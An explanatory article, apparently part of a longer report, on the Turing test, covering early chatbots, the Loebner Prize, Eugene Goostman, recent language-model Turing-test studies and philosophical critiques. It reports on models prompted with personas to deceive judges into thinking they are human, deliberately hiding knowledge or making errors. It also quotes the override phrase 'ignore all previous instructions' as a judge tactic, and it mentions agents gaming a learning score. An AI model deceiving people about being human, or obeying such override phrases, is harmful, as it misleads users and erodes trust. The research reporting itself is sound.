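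### Letting AI find the next method

Even if language models cannot become generally intelligent, they might discover a method that produces general intelligence. Marblestone told Transformer that scaling need not solve continual learning automatically, because a model that does research might invent the solution. He doubts this will happen soon because he expects language models to have difficulty producing ideas outside their own paradigm. Others are betting on automated AI researchers within a year or two.

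There is evidence for both views. Agents have beaten human experts at speeding up the training of small language models, and OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol helped train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues note that these tasks, unlike their own two questions, had a fixed measure of success. They also say they do not know how much of AI development depends on open-ended research and how much on improving a known score.

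Progress on continual learning may be measurable. Researchers could score each method by how well a model remembers last month's work while keeping its older skills, and let agents try thousands of variations. But an agent could raise that score just by keeping better notes, so someone would have to judge whether it had found a new way to learn.

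## How the Turing test is run, and what early contests showed

The Turing test is the best-known proposal for judging a machine, whichever route produced it. Turing left several of the rules vague, and organisers have filled the gaps in different ways, so a claim that a program "passed" means little unless one knows which rules applied.

### The players and the text channel

In the party game that Turing started from, the judge knows the man and the woman only as X and Y. If the judge asks the man how long his hair is, he might describe a woman's hairstyle. The woman tries to help the judge, and Turing thought she would probably do best to tell the truth. She can add "I am the woman, don't listen to him!", but this doesn't help because the man can write the same thing.

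Some readers conclude that the computer has to pass for a woman, because it takes the man's part in the machine version. The philosopher Jack Copeland, in his introduction to Turing's paper, thinks Turing probably didn't mean this, because he later gives the other part to a man. Most organisers ask the judge to tell a computer from a person. The person is still supposed to help the judge, and lazy or joking answers make the computer's task easier.

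Turing put the judge in a separate room and suggested a teleprinter link, which separates intellectual abilities from physical ones. He saw little point in making a thinking machine more human by covering it in artificial skin. The players can boast about their strength or beauty, but the judge cannot demand a demonstration.

The judge can ask about almost anything else. Turing's sample questions include a request for a sonnet, a chess problem and the sum 34,957 + 70,764. The answer to the sum comes after a pause of about 30 seconds and is wrong by 100. Turing does not remark on the error, but later in the paper he suggests that a machine playing the game would make arithmetic mistakes on purpose, since perfect accuracy would reveal that it was a machine.

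In *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?*, a BBC radio broadcast with the mathematician Max Newman and the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, Turing and Braithwaite (1952) discussed a version of the test with a jury and a single contestant. The jury judges repeatedly, and the contestant is sometimes a man, so the jury cannot safely answer "machine" every time. The machine passes if it fools a "considerable proportion" of the jury, though Turing gave no figure.

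Turing did not want the jury to include experts on machines, but otherwise he set few limits. According to IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, he said the jury could ask "anything" and the machine could use "all sorts of tricks" to seem more human.

Researchers now distinguish the three-party test of 1950 from the two-party test of 1952. The three-party test has the advantage of making the judge choose between two contestants, whereas a generous judge in a two-party test can call everyone human.

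### What counts as a pass

Two of Turing's remarks have led to very different pass marks. In the first, he asked whether the judge would "decide wrongly as often" with a machine as in the game between a man and a woman. By this standard, if judges mistake the man for the woman in 45 games out of 100, they must mistake the machine for the person in at least 45 out of 100 for it to pass.

Turing's second remark was a forecast that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average judge would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes of questioning. A machine that fooled judges in 30 games out of 100 would fulfil the forecast but fail the comparison with the man.

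Some organisers have nevertheless treated 30 per cent and five minutes as the rules of the test. This is hard to defend, because in 1952 Turing said it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood a chance with no questions barred. That is compatible with his earlier prediction only if fooling 30 per cent of judges for five minutes falls well short of passing.

*Normality and the Turing Test* (Kabbach, 2025) argues that the "average" judge in the forecast is a statistical abstraction, made by combining many people's verdicts. A single verdict is weak evidence, since a judge who guesses at random has an even chance of being right.

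The usual modern criterion is based on that even chance. A machine's win rate is the share of three-party games in which the judge picks it as the human. If judges cannot tell the machine from the person, the rate will be about 50 per cent. A much higher rate would mean that judges can see a difference but misinterpret it.

The 50 per cent criterion also saves researchers from having to run the man-woman game. Temtsin and colleagues did run it, with 37 judges, and 16 of them (43 per cent) correctly identified the man. This was not significantly different from chance, so they suggested that chance could replace the man-woman game as the pass mark. With so few games, however, the true rate of correct identification could plausibly be from about 29 to 59 per cent.

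The judges took 24 minutes on average to decide which participant was the man and which was the woman, which suggests that five minutes is too short for a careful judge.

A 50 per cent threshold is less justified in a two-party test. If judges call real people human 70 per cent of the time and a machine human 50 per cent of the time, the machine meets the threshold even though judges can evidently still detect a difference. A fair test would compare the machine's rate with the rate for real people.

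### How ELIZA made a reply

Early programs could hold a conversation without anything close to general intelligence. ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the 1960s, worked by rearranging the user's own words. Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, explains how it would answer the sentence "It seems that you hate me":

1. The program scans the sentence for keywords and finds "you".
2. It tries the patterns stored with that keyword. One pattern is any words, then "you", then any words, then "me".
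3. The sentence fits, so the program divides it into four parts: "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me".
4. A reply stored with the pattern reads "What makes you think I … you", with a gap for the third part. The program inserts "hate" and prints "What makes you think I hate you".

The program needs no information about hatred to do this. If the user had typed "It seems that you flurble me", the same rule would have produced "What makes you think I flurble you".

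When a sentence contained several keywords, ELIZA used the one with the highest rank. Weizenbaum ranked "everybody" above "I", because people who say "everybody" usually have someone particular in mind. If a user typed "I know everybody laughed at me", the program could then ask who the user was thinking of. If it found no keyword, it made an empty remark or returned to something the user had said earlier. The largest set Weizenbaum had tried contained about 50 keywords.

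ELIZA's best-known script imitated a psychotherapist in the style of Carl Rogers, who encouraged patients to talk by reflecting their statements back to them. Weizenbaum chose this role because a therapist can act as if they know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the therapist has a reason for asking, so a program can give the same reply without understanding it and still seem intelligent.

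The ELIZA effect is the tendency to see understanding or intelligence in a program because its output resembles a person's. Weizenbaum recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on ELIZA for months, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

Gonçalves notes that Weizenbaum called his experiment a "striking form of Turing's test". It was a very loose form, since users did not have to compare the program with a person or decide which was which. They were trying to have a conversation, so they were much easier to satisfy than a judge looking for mistakes.

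### PARRY and the psychiatrists

The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby developed PARRY at Stanford, a program that simulated a man with paranoid delusions. It kept numerical levels of fear, anger and mistrust, which rose when the interviewer touched on a sensitive subject and made its answers more hostile or evasive. Unlike ELIZA, it had a simple internal model of the character it simulated.

Colby's team had psychiatrists interview PARRY and real patients by teletype, then sent transcripts to other psychiatrists and to computer scientists. Colby and Hilf (1972) reported in *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews* that 21 of the 41 psychiatrists who replied and 32 of the 67 computer scientists correctly picked out the program, about as many as would be expected by chance.

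This was a better experiment than informal chats with ELIZA, because the judges compared the program with real people and had to reach a verdict. But they only read transcripts, so they could not follow up on a suspicious answer, and the interviewers had been assessing a patient, not trying to expose a machine. A paranoid patient may also change the subject or refuse to answer, so judges could attribute to paranoia the faults that might have exposed the program. The result supports Colby's narrower claim that PARRY resembled a paranoid patient in an interview, but it gives little evidence of how the program would have done as an ordinary person under free questioning.

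### The Loebner Prize

In 1991 the American businessman Hugh Loebner started an annual contest for programs that tried to pass as human. The first was a restricted two-party test in which each contestant chose one topic and the judges had to keep to it. The judges ranked the contestants by how human they seemed, and the best program won a bronze medal and a few thousand dollars even if it fooled nobody. Loebner also offered $100,000 for a program that passed the full test.

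The first winner was PC Therapist, by Joseph Weintraub, which five of the ten judges took for a person. Its topic was "whimsical conversation", a clever choice because people don't expect whimsical remarks to follow from one another. Three judges mistook a human contestant, Cynthia Clay, for a computer, apparently because her answers to questions about Shakespeare showed so much knowledge. PC Therapist also won the next two contests.

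In 1994 Stuart Shieber, a computer scientist at Harvard, criticised the contest in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*. He objected to the limited topics and to a rule against judges using "trickery or guile", because together they prevented the probing questions that give the test its value. He also thought the prize premature. He suggested that an annual prize for human flight in Leonardo da Vinci's time might have been won by people jumping with springs on their feet. They could have kept improving the springs for decades without getting any closer to flying.

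Loebner replied that nobody had formally tried Turing's test before, and that this alone justified the contest. He also expected it to encourage work on AI and measure the state of the art. His first point is reasonable, because the early contests revealed problems that were harder to see on paper, such as the effect of letting a contestant choose the topic, but it only justifies holding a few trials rather than an annual prize. Shieber's argument about springs is a good answer to the other two points, since a program could become a better contestant without becoming much more intelligent.

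Later rule changes addressed some of the criticism. The organisers dropped the limit on topics in 1995 and adopted the three-party test in 2004. According to Temtsin and colleagues, the organisers also introduced a silver medal, worth $25,000, for a program that convinced half the judges. They reserved the $100,000 prize for a version of the "Total Turing Test", which in its original form requires a robot that can sense and act in the world. They did this partly because some programs had become better at the game without showing any capacity for thought.

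In 1995 Marvin Minsky urged Loebner to "revoke his stupid prize" and offered $100 to anyone who could persuade Loebner to do so. Loebner announced that Minsky was now a co-sponsor, because the contest would end when somebody won the top prize, and the winner would therefore have earned Minsky's $100. Nobody ever won the top prize or the silver medal. In the last contest, in 2019, the public voted for their favourite program and there were no human contestants.

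### Eugene Goostman

The most famous claim of a pass came from a separate event that the University of Reading organised at the Royal Society in London in June 2014. The winning program, Eugene Goostman, posed as a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine. Each judge questioned it alongside a hidden person for five minutes, and 10 of the 30 judges (33 per cent) took it for human. The organisers announced that a machine had passed the Turing test for the first time, and BBVA OpenMind's *The Future of Human-Machine Communications* describes the event the same way.

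The announcement depended on using Turing's forecast as the pass mark. Nine mistaken judges would have made 30 per cent, and Goostman fooled ten. It clearly fell short of the modern criterion, since judges who could not tell it from a person would have been wrong about 15 times. The organisers did not run a man-woman game, so they could not say whether Goostman had met Turing's other standard.

Critics also objected to the persona. A boy writing in a foreign language has an excuse for bad grammar, odd jokes and not knowing things that an English-speaking adult would know. Copeland thought the persona might have made the judges more tolerant. Turing's 1952 rules seem to allow this kind of pretence, but it made the result less impressive. To find out how well Goostman imitated its character, the organisers would have had to compare it with real Ukrainian 13-year-olds writing in English.

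The program's replies could also steer the conversation. When the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked an online version how many legs a camel has, it answered "something between 2 and 4" and then asked about his job. Such replies can use up much of a five-minute conversation, especially when the judge must also question a second contestant.

Gonçalves argues that Turing meant to exclude programs of this sort, because a machine qualifies only if nobody engineered it specifically to pass. Turing did say in 1951 that it would be "a gross form of cheating" to arrange a machine's education so that it merely built up a structure its designer had planned. But he was discussing how a machine learns, and elsewhere he accepted deliberate mistakes and tricks during the game. He probably saw no need to ban tricks because he expected free questioning to expose a machine that relied on them alone.

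Turing's own example of such questioning is far more demanding than most of these contests were. An imaginary judge asks a machine that has written a sonnet whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day". The machine answers that it wouldn't scan. The judge suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, and the machine replies that nobody wants to be compared to one. When the judge points out that Christmas is a winter's day, the machine explains that the phrase means a typical winter's day, not a special one. A program cannot sustain this conversation by turning questions back on the judge or changing the subject, but the judge has to stay on one topic long enough to find that out.

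## Language models in the Turing test

A language model can stay on one subject and answer follow-up questions, so it doesn't need to change the subject as Eugene Goostman did. The best-known early tests of language models used the two-party version. In May 2024 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, reported that judges took GPT-4 for a person in 54 per cent of five-minute conversations. The figure was 50 per cent for the older GPT-3.5 and 22 per cent for ELIZA.

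Jones and Bergen used 50 per cent as the pass mark and concluded that GPT-4 had passed. However, judges recognised real people as human 67 per cent of the time, so they could still see some difference between GPT-4 and a person. In another two-party test, judges took GPT-4o, a later model, for human 77 per cent of the time.

The instructions given to language models affected their results even in early Turing tests. Temtsin and colleagues recount a 2023 online study by Jones and Bergen in which ELIZA did better than three of the eight chatbots that used GPT-4. The researchers had varied the prompts and settings across those eight.

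### GPT-4.5 against people

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) moved to the harder three-party version. They released the first results in 2025, and the journal PNAS published the full study in May 2026. They recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

Each participant played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human contestant. The judge saw two chat windows side by side and knew that one contestant was a machine. Both contestants tried to seem human. The judge could chat for up to five minutes before picking the contestant they thought was human. Software delayed the machine's messages according to their length, so that instant replies wouldn't give it away.

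GPT-4.5 and Llama 3.1 each played with two prompts. The basic prompt told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the judge it was human. The persona prompt also told it what sort of person to be: young, introverted, familiar with internet culture and fond of slang. GPT-4o, with only the basic prompt, and ELIZA served as comparisons. After exclusions there were 1,023 games, with these win rates:

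| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1, basic prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 won 185 of its 254 games, or 72.8 per cent. If the games were independent, the standard error would be

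√(0.728 × 0.272 / 254) = 0.028.

If the games were independent, the true rate would probably be within about two standard errors of the result, between 67 and 78 per cent. They weren't fully independent. Each judge was meant to meet this version of GPT-4.5 only once, but the same person could be its human opponent several times, and someone who wrote stiffly might lose every time. The range should therefore probably be somewhat wider, but it is very unlikely to extend down to 50 per cent.

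Llama's result is less clear. Jones and Bergen count it as a pass with the undergraduates because its win rate was not significantly below 50 per cent. But 49 wins in 108 games is compatible with a true rate from about 36 to 55 per cent, so the undergraduates may have been better than chance at telling Llama from another student.

Judges who guessed at random would also produce a win rate of about 50 per cent. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to check for this, and judges correctly rejected it in 77 per cent of games. Even so, up to 46 per cent of the verdicts in ELIZA's games could have been guesses, half of them wrong, if attentive judges never mistook it for a human. The judges' comments suggest a lower figure, because some chose ELIZA for a reason, such as thinking that an AI would not be so rude. Guessing pulls a win rate towards 50 per cent, so it cannot explain GPT-4.5's 73 per cent,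 but it could have made Llama's 45 per cent look closer to a pass than it was.

Strictly speaking, judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human too often for it to be indistinguishable from a person. Jones and Bergen reply that two real people would also win at different rates, since one might fit the judge's idea of a human better. They add that the human contestants might have matched GPT-4.5 if they had also been playing an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

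### How much the persona mattered

The persona raised GPT-4.5's win rate from 36 to 73 per cent. The basic prompt already gave the model a goal and a good deal of information, including recent news and facts that the human contestants would know, such as the pay on Prolific or the psychology courses on offer. Yet with that prompt, neither GPT-4.5 nor GPT-4o did significantly better than ELIZA. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out how to do so.

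Jones and Bergen found this persona by trying five prompts and seven models in an exploratory study and keeping the best combinations. The results therefore show what a carefully chosen prompt can do, and a typical prompt might do much worse. GPT-4o's 21 per cent, scored without a persona, is not a fair measure of its ability, since it scored 77 per cent with one in the two-party test.

Temtsin and colleagues object that the persona Jones and Bergen gave GPT-4 in 2024, a young person who wrote briefly, used slang and made spelling mistakes, strongly resembled Goostman's. They suspect that GPT-4 passed by "social engineering". Jones and Bergen answer that every program needs some kind of instructions, and that developers could train a model to behave this way without a prompt. They also argue that tricks of style are not enough in a three-party test, because the machine has to seem more human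 than a real person whom the interrogator questions at the same time.

This answers the comparison with Goostman well, since Goostman's persona mainly excused its failures. But style can still decide a close contest, especially when judges focus on it.

### What the judges asked

Judges made small talk in 61 per cent of games, asking, for example, about the contestant's day or job. They asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in half the games, and asked outright whether the contestant was human in 19 per cent. Only 12 per cent of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, such as the sum and the chess problem in Turing's examples.

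The conversations left little time for anything demanding. A typical one had eight messages, four from each side. Turing's imaginary exchange about the sonnet has the same number, so a judge who tried it would have had no time for another subject.

The most successful judges typed nonsense or tried to override the model's prompt with a command such as "ignore all previous instructions". Few judges tried either tactic, and those who did may have been better at the game anyway, so it isn't clear how much they helped. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least effective. Jones and Bergen suggest that these are easy for a language model to answer because people have written so much about being in love or feeling the wind on their face.

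When judges explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned writing style (27 per cent) or the flow of the conversation (23 per cent), though some just had a feeling. The most accurate verdicts tended to cite a contestant's lack of knowledge or way of handling questions, such as always asking one back. One judge picked a contestant as the human for not knowing something that "any AI should know". To pass as human, a language model therefore has to hide its breadth of knowledge and its habits of writing and conversation, as well as its skill at arithmetic.

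The undergraduates were better judges than the people from Prolific. They asked more questions about logic and mathematics, and they could ask a fellow student about campus slang or places to have lunch. But they were more accurate with almost every kind of question, so their choice of questions doesn't fully explain the gap. Even so, they usually picked GPT-4.5 with its persona as the human over another student. Neither age nor experience with chatbots consistently predicted who would judge well.

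### Fifteen-minute games

The five-minute games are an obvious weakness of the main experiment, so Jones and Bergen ran another with 205 people from Prolific. Every game lasted 15 minutes, and judges could not finish early. A typical conversation had 22 messages. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so Jones and Bergen used GPT-5 with the same persona.

GPT-5 won 89 of 150 games (59.3 per cent), Llama 3.1 won 84 of 151 (55.6 per cent) and ELIZA won 16 of 95 (16.8 per cent). Judges still could not reliably identify either language model. GPT-5's lead over its human opponents was only just statistically significant, and its true win rate could plausibly be between 51 and 67 per cent.

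GPT-5's win rate was lower than the 76 per cent that GPT-4.5 achieved with Prolific judges, but the change of model makes it impossible to tell how much the extra time contributed. Llama gives a better comparison because it played both versions with the same persona. Its win rate with Prolific judges fell from 65 to 56 per cent, and ELIZA's fell from 27 to 17 per cent. Either drop could be due to chance, but together they suggest that more time helps judges a little, though it did not help them enough to identify the language models.

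### The test that GPT-4-Turbo failed

Temtsin and colleagues got nearly the opposite result. They had 37 judges compare GPT-4-Turbo with a person, with no time limit, in the laboratory at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand where they ran the man-woman game. All but one judge identified the machine.

| | Jones and Bergen, 5 minutes | Jones and Bergen, 15 minutes | Temtsin and colleagues |
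|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 | GPT-4-Turbo |
| Persona | Introverted young person who uses slang | The same | Student who writes formally but makes grammatical errors |
| Length | Up to 5 minutes | 15 minutes | No limit, 14 minutes on average |
| Setting | Online | Online | Laboratory |
| Games | 254 | 150 | 37 |
| Pass mark | 50% | 50% | 57%, from the man-woman game |
| Machine's win rate | 73% | 59% | 3% |

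The different pass marks don't explain the disagreement, because GPT-4-Turbo failed by either standard and GPT-4.5 would have passed by either. The small number of games doesn't explain it either, since one win in 37 would be unlikely if the true win rate were above about 14 per cent.

Temtsin and colleagues thought that the time limit explained why Jones and Bergen had reached a different conclusion about GPT-4. It may have contributed, but two findings suggest that it was not the main cause. GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 still passed as human after 15 minutes, slightly longer than the average game in New Zealand. In the New Zealand games, game length also did not predict whether the judge was right.

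The model and the prompt are more likely explanations. GPT-4-Turbo was older than the other models, and Jones and Bergen report that earlier three-party tests of older language models also had detection rates above 90 per cent. The New Zealand prompt called for formal language, few questions and frequent grammatical errors, an odd combination for a student. It also included an instruction to wait before answering, which a language model cannot do by itself. Unless other software delayed the replies, their speed may have revealed that they came from a machine.

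But even ELIZA won 23 per cent of its games in the five-minute study, so a weaker model and a worse prompt are probably not the whole explanation. The New Zealand judges may also have been more careful. They came in person, practised with a dummy chatbot and could question the contestants for as long as they liked. To separate these causes, researchers would have to test both models with both prompts, using the same group of judges.

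*The Turing Test*, an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, takes the stricter view that no reported test has met Turing's conditions. This view is easiest to defend for the five-minute games. The 15-minute games are harder to dismiss as too short, because Turing never set a minimum length.

### Judging answers without asking questions

A much larger study, *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2025), tested imitation in pictures as well as words. It collected answers from 636 people and 37 AI systems, then ran 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges and 10 AI judges. In most tests, the judge saw one answer or a conversation transcript and had to say whether it came from a person or a machine.

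In one of the six tasks, people and machines named three things they saw in a picture. In another, the judge saw either the path a person's eyes had taken across an image or a path that a program had generated. The last column below averages the other two, so random guessing would give 50 per cent.

| Task | Human answers judged human | AI answers judged AI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a caption for a picture | 67% | 46% | 57% |
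| Give a word associated with another word | 58% | 47% | 53% |
| Hold a conversation | 66% | 47% | 57% |
| Name the main colour in a picture | 55% | 61% | 58% |
| Name three things in a picture | 53% | 63% | 58% |
| Move the eyes across a picture | 63% | 50% | 57% |

The judges did only slightly better than chance, although many of the systems were much weaker than GPT-4. GPT-4o, which performed all six tasks, was even harder to detect than the average machine, with detection rates between 44 and 56 per cent.

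Some of these scores reflect the difficulty of judging more than the quality of the imitation. A single word gives a judge almost no evidence. When Zhang and colleagues overlaid eye movements from one picture on a different picture, judges still did no better than chance at telling people from machines. The judges evidently had little idea what normal eye movements look like.

The same researchers got a very different result from a live test closer to Turing's. Judges questioned a person and GPT-3.5 for up to 20 exchanges on topics they chose themselves, and identified the machine every time, even when the human contestants tried to imitate a machine. Unlike the people who read transcripts, these judges could look for weaknesses. GPT-3.5 also sometimes refused a question on the grounds that it was an AI, which made it easier to identify.

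Zhang and colleagues then repeated the live test with a version of Llama 3 that had its safeguards disabled. In 188 games with 28 participants, judges no longer achieved perfect accuracy, though they did better with more exchanges. This result supports the view that the choice of model explains part of the disagreement over GPT-4-Turbo.

Thirty-three AI experts who took the language tests were better than other judges at recognising machine answers, but no better at recognising human ones. Jones and Bergen found no consistent benefit from knowing about language models, but they asked ordinary participants to rate their own knowledge, which is a weaker test than recruiting experts. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, judges who first practised with feedback on their verdicts improved slightly, but the gains were not statistically significant.

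### Machines as judges

Zhang and colleagues also trained simple programs to act as judges. Each program turned an answer into a list of numbers and learned a boundary between human and machine answers. For picture captions, the program recognised 72 per cent of the human answers and 83 per cent of the machine ones without seeing the pictures. The programs also beat human judges on the word association, object naming and eye movement tasks, but did worse on colour naming.

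This advantage came partly from training. The programs learned from thousands of labelled examples, whereas most of the human judges had none. When Zhang and colleagues trained the caption program on only 40 examples, human judges who had received similar feedback outperformed it. The programs were also less accurate on machines that had not appeared in their training.

General chatbots can be very poor judges. According to the Russian business publication Инк, researchers at Université Paris Cité had seven of them, including ChatGPT 4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, question 20 volunteers and one another. Each chatbot could ask up to ten questions. Each judge questioned seven chatbots twice. The judges identified the chatbot as a machine in only three of these 98 checks.

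The persona helped here too. In one round the hidden chatbots had a short instruction to act human, and in the other they played a 21-year-old runner who liked the jazz trumpet and might make typing mistakes. All three detections came in the round without the persona, where the chatbots were recognizable by their neat, highly structured answers. With the persona, their answers averaged 39 words, almost the same as the volunteers' 38. The chatbots judged other chatbots to be human more often than they did the volunteers, so agreement among AI judges would be poor evidence that someone online is a person.

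### The Kurzweil–Kapor bet

A much longer test may still take place. In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor $20,000 that a machine would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. Under their rules, three judges each interview the machine and three people for two hours each. The machine must convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank the contestants by how human they seem, and the machine's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the people.

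The experiments so far do not settle the bet, because none used two-hour interviews. A judge with that much time could return to a story from the first ten minutes and check whether the details had changed. The bet's rules allow contestants to invent their life histories, so a model could use a persona.

Kapor argued that a skilled judge would eventually detect a machine that lacked a human body and human experience. Jones and Bergen's results count against part of this argument, since questions about human experience were among the least useful for identifying the machine. But their judges were ordinary people with little time, and in the live test by Zhang and colleagues, the machine became easier to detect as the conversation went on.

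With only three judges, a single contest could also easily give a misleading result. If the judges' verdicts were independent, a machine with a 30 per cent chance of fooling each judge would have about a 22 per cent chance of fooling at least two of them, though it would still have to meet the ranking requirement.

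## Does the Turing test measure intelligence or progress?

People could agree that a machine had passed the Turing test and still disagree about what that showed. Critics object that a machine could pass without being intelligent, that an intelligent machine could fail, and that the results are a poor guide to progress in AI. Stricter rules would answer some of these objections but strengthen others.

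### A machine that looks up its replies

In his 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block imagined a team of programmers who list every possible conversation of up to an hour in which one side's replies are all sensible. To make the replies convincing, they might write whatever Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations on its list that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and prints the next line. After the judge's second sentence, it looks for conversations that begin with all three lines so far, and it repeats this process until the hour is up.

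The machine would have a sensible reply to anything, but Block concludes that it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it made a clever pun, the credit would belong to the programmer who thought of it. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and seems brilliant, but needs no skill at chess because he copies each one's moves against the other.

Block claims that behaviour alone cannot show whether a machine is intelligent, because some ways of producing sensible replies, such as looking them up, don't count as intelligence. He does not think that an intelligent machine has to work as a person does, and says it would be chauvinism to call Martians unintelligent just because their minds worked differently.

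The list would be impossibly long. Suppose a conversation has 100 words, about as many as Turing's imaginary exchange about the sonnet, and ten words could sensibly come next at each point. There would be 10^100 possible conversations, while the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Block also describes a smaller version that stores one reply to each thing the judge might say, so that only the judge's words multiply the possibilities. If the judge types half of the 100 words, this version still needs about 10^50 entries, roughly the number of atoms in the Earth. An hour's conversation would contain thousands of words, so either list would be far longer.

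Stuart Shieber, the critic of the Loebner Prize, used this fact to defend the Turing test. *There can be no Turing-Test--passing memorizing machines* (Shieber, 2014) argues that such a machine would run out of storage in less than a minute of testing, even if it filled the observable universe. A universe with ten times the radius would add less than a second, because each extra bit of conversation doubles the storage the machine needs.

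Block can answer that his point is about the concept of intelligence, which does not depend on the size of the universe. He also considered a stricter definition that requires the machine to produce its replies without an exponential explosion of search. But he regards this as a condition on the machine's inner workings, which a test of behaviour cannot check. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, replies that a long enough test does check it, because a machine that passed by memorising replies would be too large to exist.

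Language models are far too small to work like Block's machine, which looks up stored replies. A trillion weights could not store 10^50 replies, so a model that copes with unexpected questions must produce most of its answers in some other way. That process may not be intelligent, but critics of language models need a different argument from Block's to show that it isn't.

### The test as an interactive proof

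A machine could also pass once by luck, just as a monkey hitting keys at random could, with astronomically small probability, type an hour of perfect replies. To explain how a judge can rule this out, Shieber compares the test to an interactive proof, a method from computer science in which one party convinces another by answering unpredictable questions.

Suppose Peter claims that two large networks of dots and lines have different structures, and Victoria cannot check this herself. She secretly picks one network, rearranges its dots to disguise it, and asks Peter which one it was. If the networks differ, he can work out the answer. If they have the same structure, the disguised copy matches both, and he can only guess. He has a one in two chance of guessing right once, but only about a one in a million chance of guessing right 20 times in a row. If he keeps answering correctly, Victoria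 can soon be almost certain that the networks differ, even without a conventional proof.

Similar reasoning applies to a sample of conversation. If a machine could reply sensibly in at most half of all possible exchanges, its chance of succeeding in over three-quarters of a random sample of k exchanges would be less than e^(−k/16). This bound is about 1 in 500 for 100 exchanges and 1 in 140 million for 300.

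Shieber offers this as an analogy, not a mathematical proof, and its strength depends on how well the judges' questions represent everything they could ask. Judges do not choose their questions at random. In most of Jones and Bergen's games they made small talk, so the results are good evidence that GPT-4.5 can make small talk and weaker evidence about its other abilities. Shieber also claims only to have answered Block, and accepts that some other argument might show that passing the test is not enough to establish intelligence.

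### The Chinese room

The best-known other argument comes from the philosopher John Searle's 1980 paper *Minds, Brains, and Programs*. Searle imagines himself in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He follows the rules, which mention only the shapes of the characters, and sends back replies that Chinese readers find fluent, even though he doesn't understand any Chinese. Searle argues that a computer running a program also only follows rules about symbols, and that running a program therefore cannot be enough for understanding.

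The main reply is that Searle, the rulebook and his notes might understand Chinese as a system even though Searle alone doesn't, just as a person can understand Chinese though no single neuron in their brain does. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook, leave the room and still understand no Chinese. Defenders of the reply say his head would then contain a second system, which understood Chinese even though he did not. Shieber thinks Searle's argument rests on an article of faith "too woolly to argue against".

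Even if Searle is right that a program could handle every task people handle without understanding any of them, that program would still be an AGI under a task-based definition. His argument therefore matters much less for measuring what machines can do than for deciding whether they have minds.

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad adds that nobody can observe another person's mind directly either. In a post on a University of Southampton site, he argues that if a system could do everything a person can, indistinguishably from a person, we would be no less able to tell whether it had a mind than we are with other people. He thinks fooling 30 per cent of people for five minutes falls far short of this.

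### Gullible judges

In real contests, people are easy to fool. Marcus, in *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*, calls the test "a test of human gullibility". Block had made a similar complaint after seeing how ELIZA impressed its users. He thought it silly for a machine's intelligence to depend on how suspicious its judges were.

How easily people are fooled depends on what they are trying to do. *Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport, 2026) borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between friendly conversation and aggressive probing. ELIZA's admirers were having a friendly conversation, whereas Jones and Bergen's judges had to work out which of two partners was ELIZA and which was a person, and they were usually right. Marcus says he would not care much about a pass even on a harder test, but he also doubts that today's models could fool a trained judge for hours. If he is right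 about the models, better judges and longer games could make the test measure much more than gullibility.

Turing did not want experts as judges, though he knew how readily people see a mind in a machine. Gonçalves quotes his 1948 remark that playing chess against a machine gives "a definite feeling that one is pitting one's wits against something alive". Gonçalves suggests two reasons for excluding experts. The first is that someone who can explain how a machine works may refuse to see intelligence in it, and people often decide that a task never needed intelligence once a machine can do it (the AI effect). The second is that Turing wanted to know when ordinary people's idea of machines had changed, and experts might be too close to notice. Prejudice is less of a worry in a blind test, since a judge who doesn't know which contestant is the machine cannot dismiss its answers just because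 a machine gave them.

### Intelligent machines that fail

In Turing's example, the contestant adds 34,957 and 70,764 slowly and gets the wrong answer. A calculator would give the right answer immediately, and the judge would know it was a machine. Each improvement, such as better recall of facts or cleaner prose, adds to what a machine must hide to pass the test.

Kabbach concluded that the Turing test is aimed at normal intelligence, including normal mistakes. Few people want a language model that spells as badly as the average person, so he thought models built for practical use were unlikely to pass. He accepted that developers could train a model to make mistakes, but thought finding the right ones would be a serious scientific challenge. GPT-4.5's success suggests that a page of instructions can do much to help a model pass, at least in a five-minute test.

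Ordinary chatbots can fail for a simpler reason. The Conversation's *AI is closer than ever to passing the Turing test for intelligence* points out that developers often design them to say they are not human. A chatbot that does this fails the test immediately, whatever else it can do.

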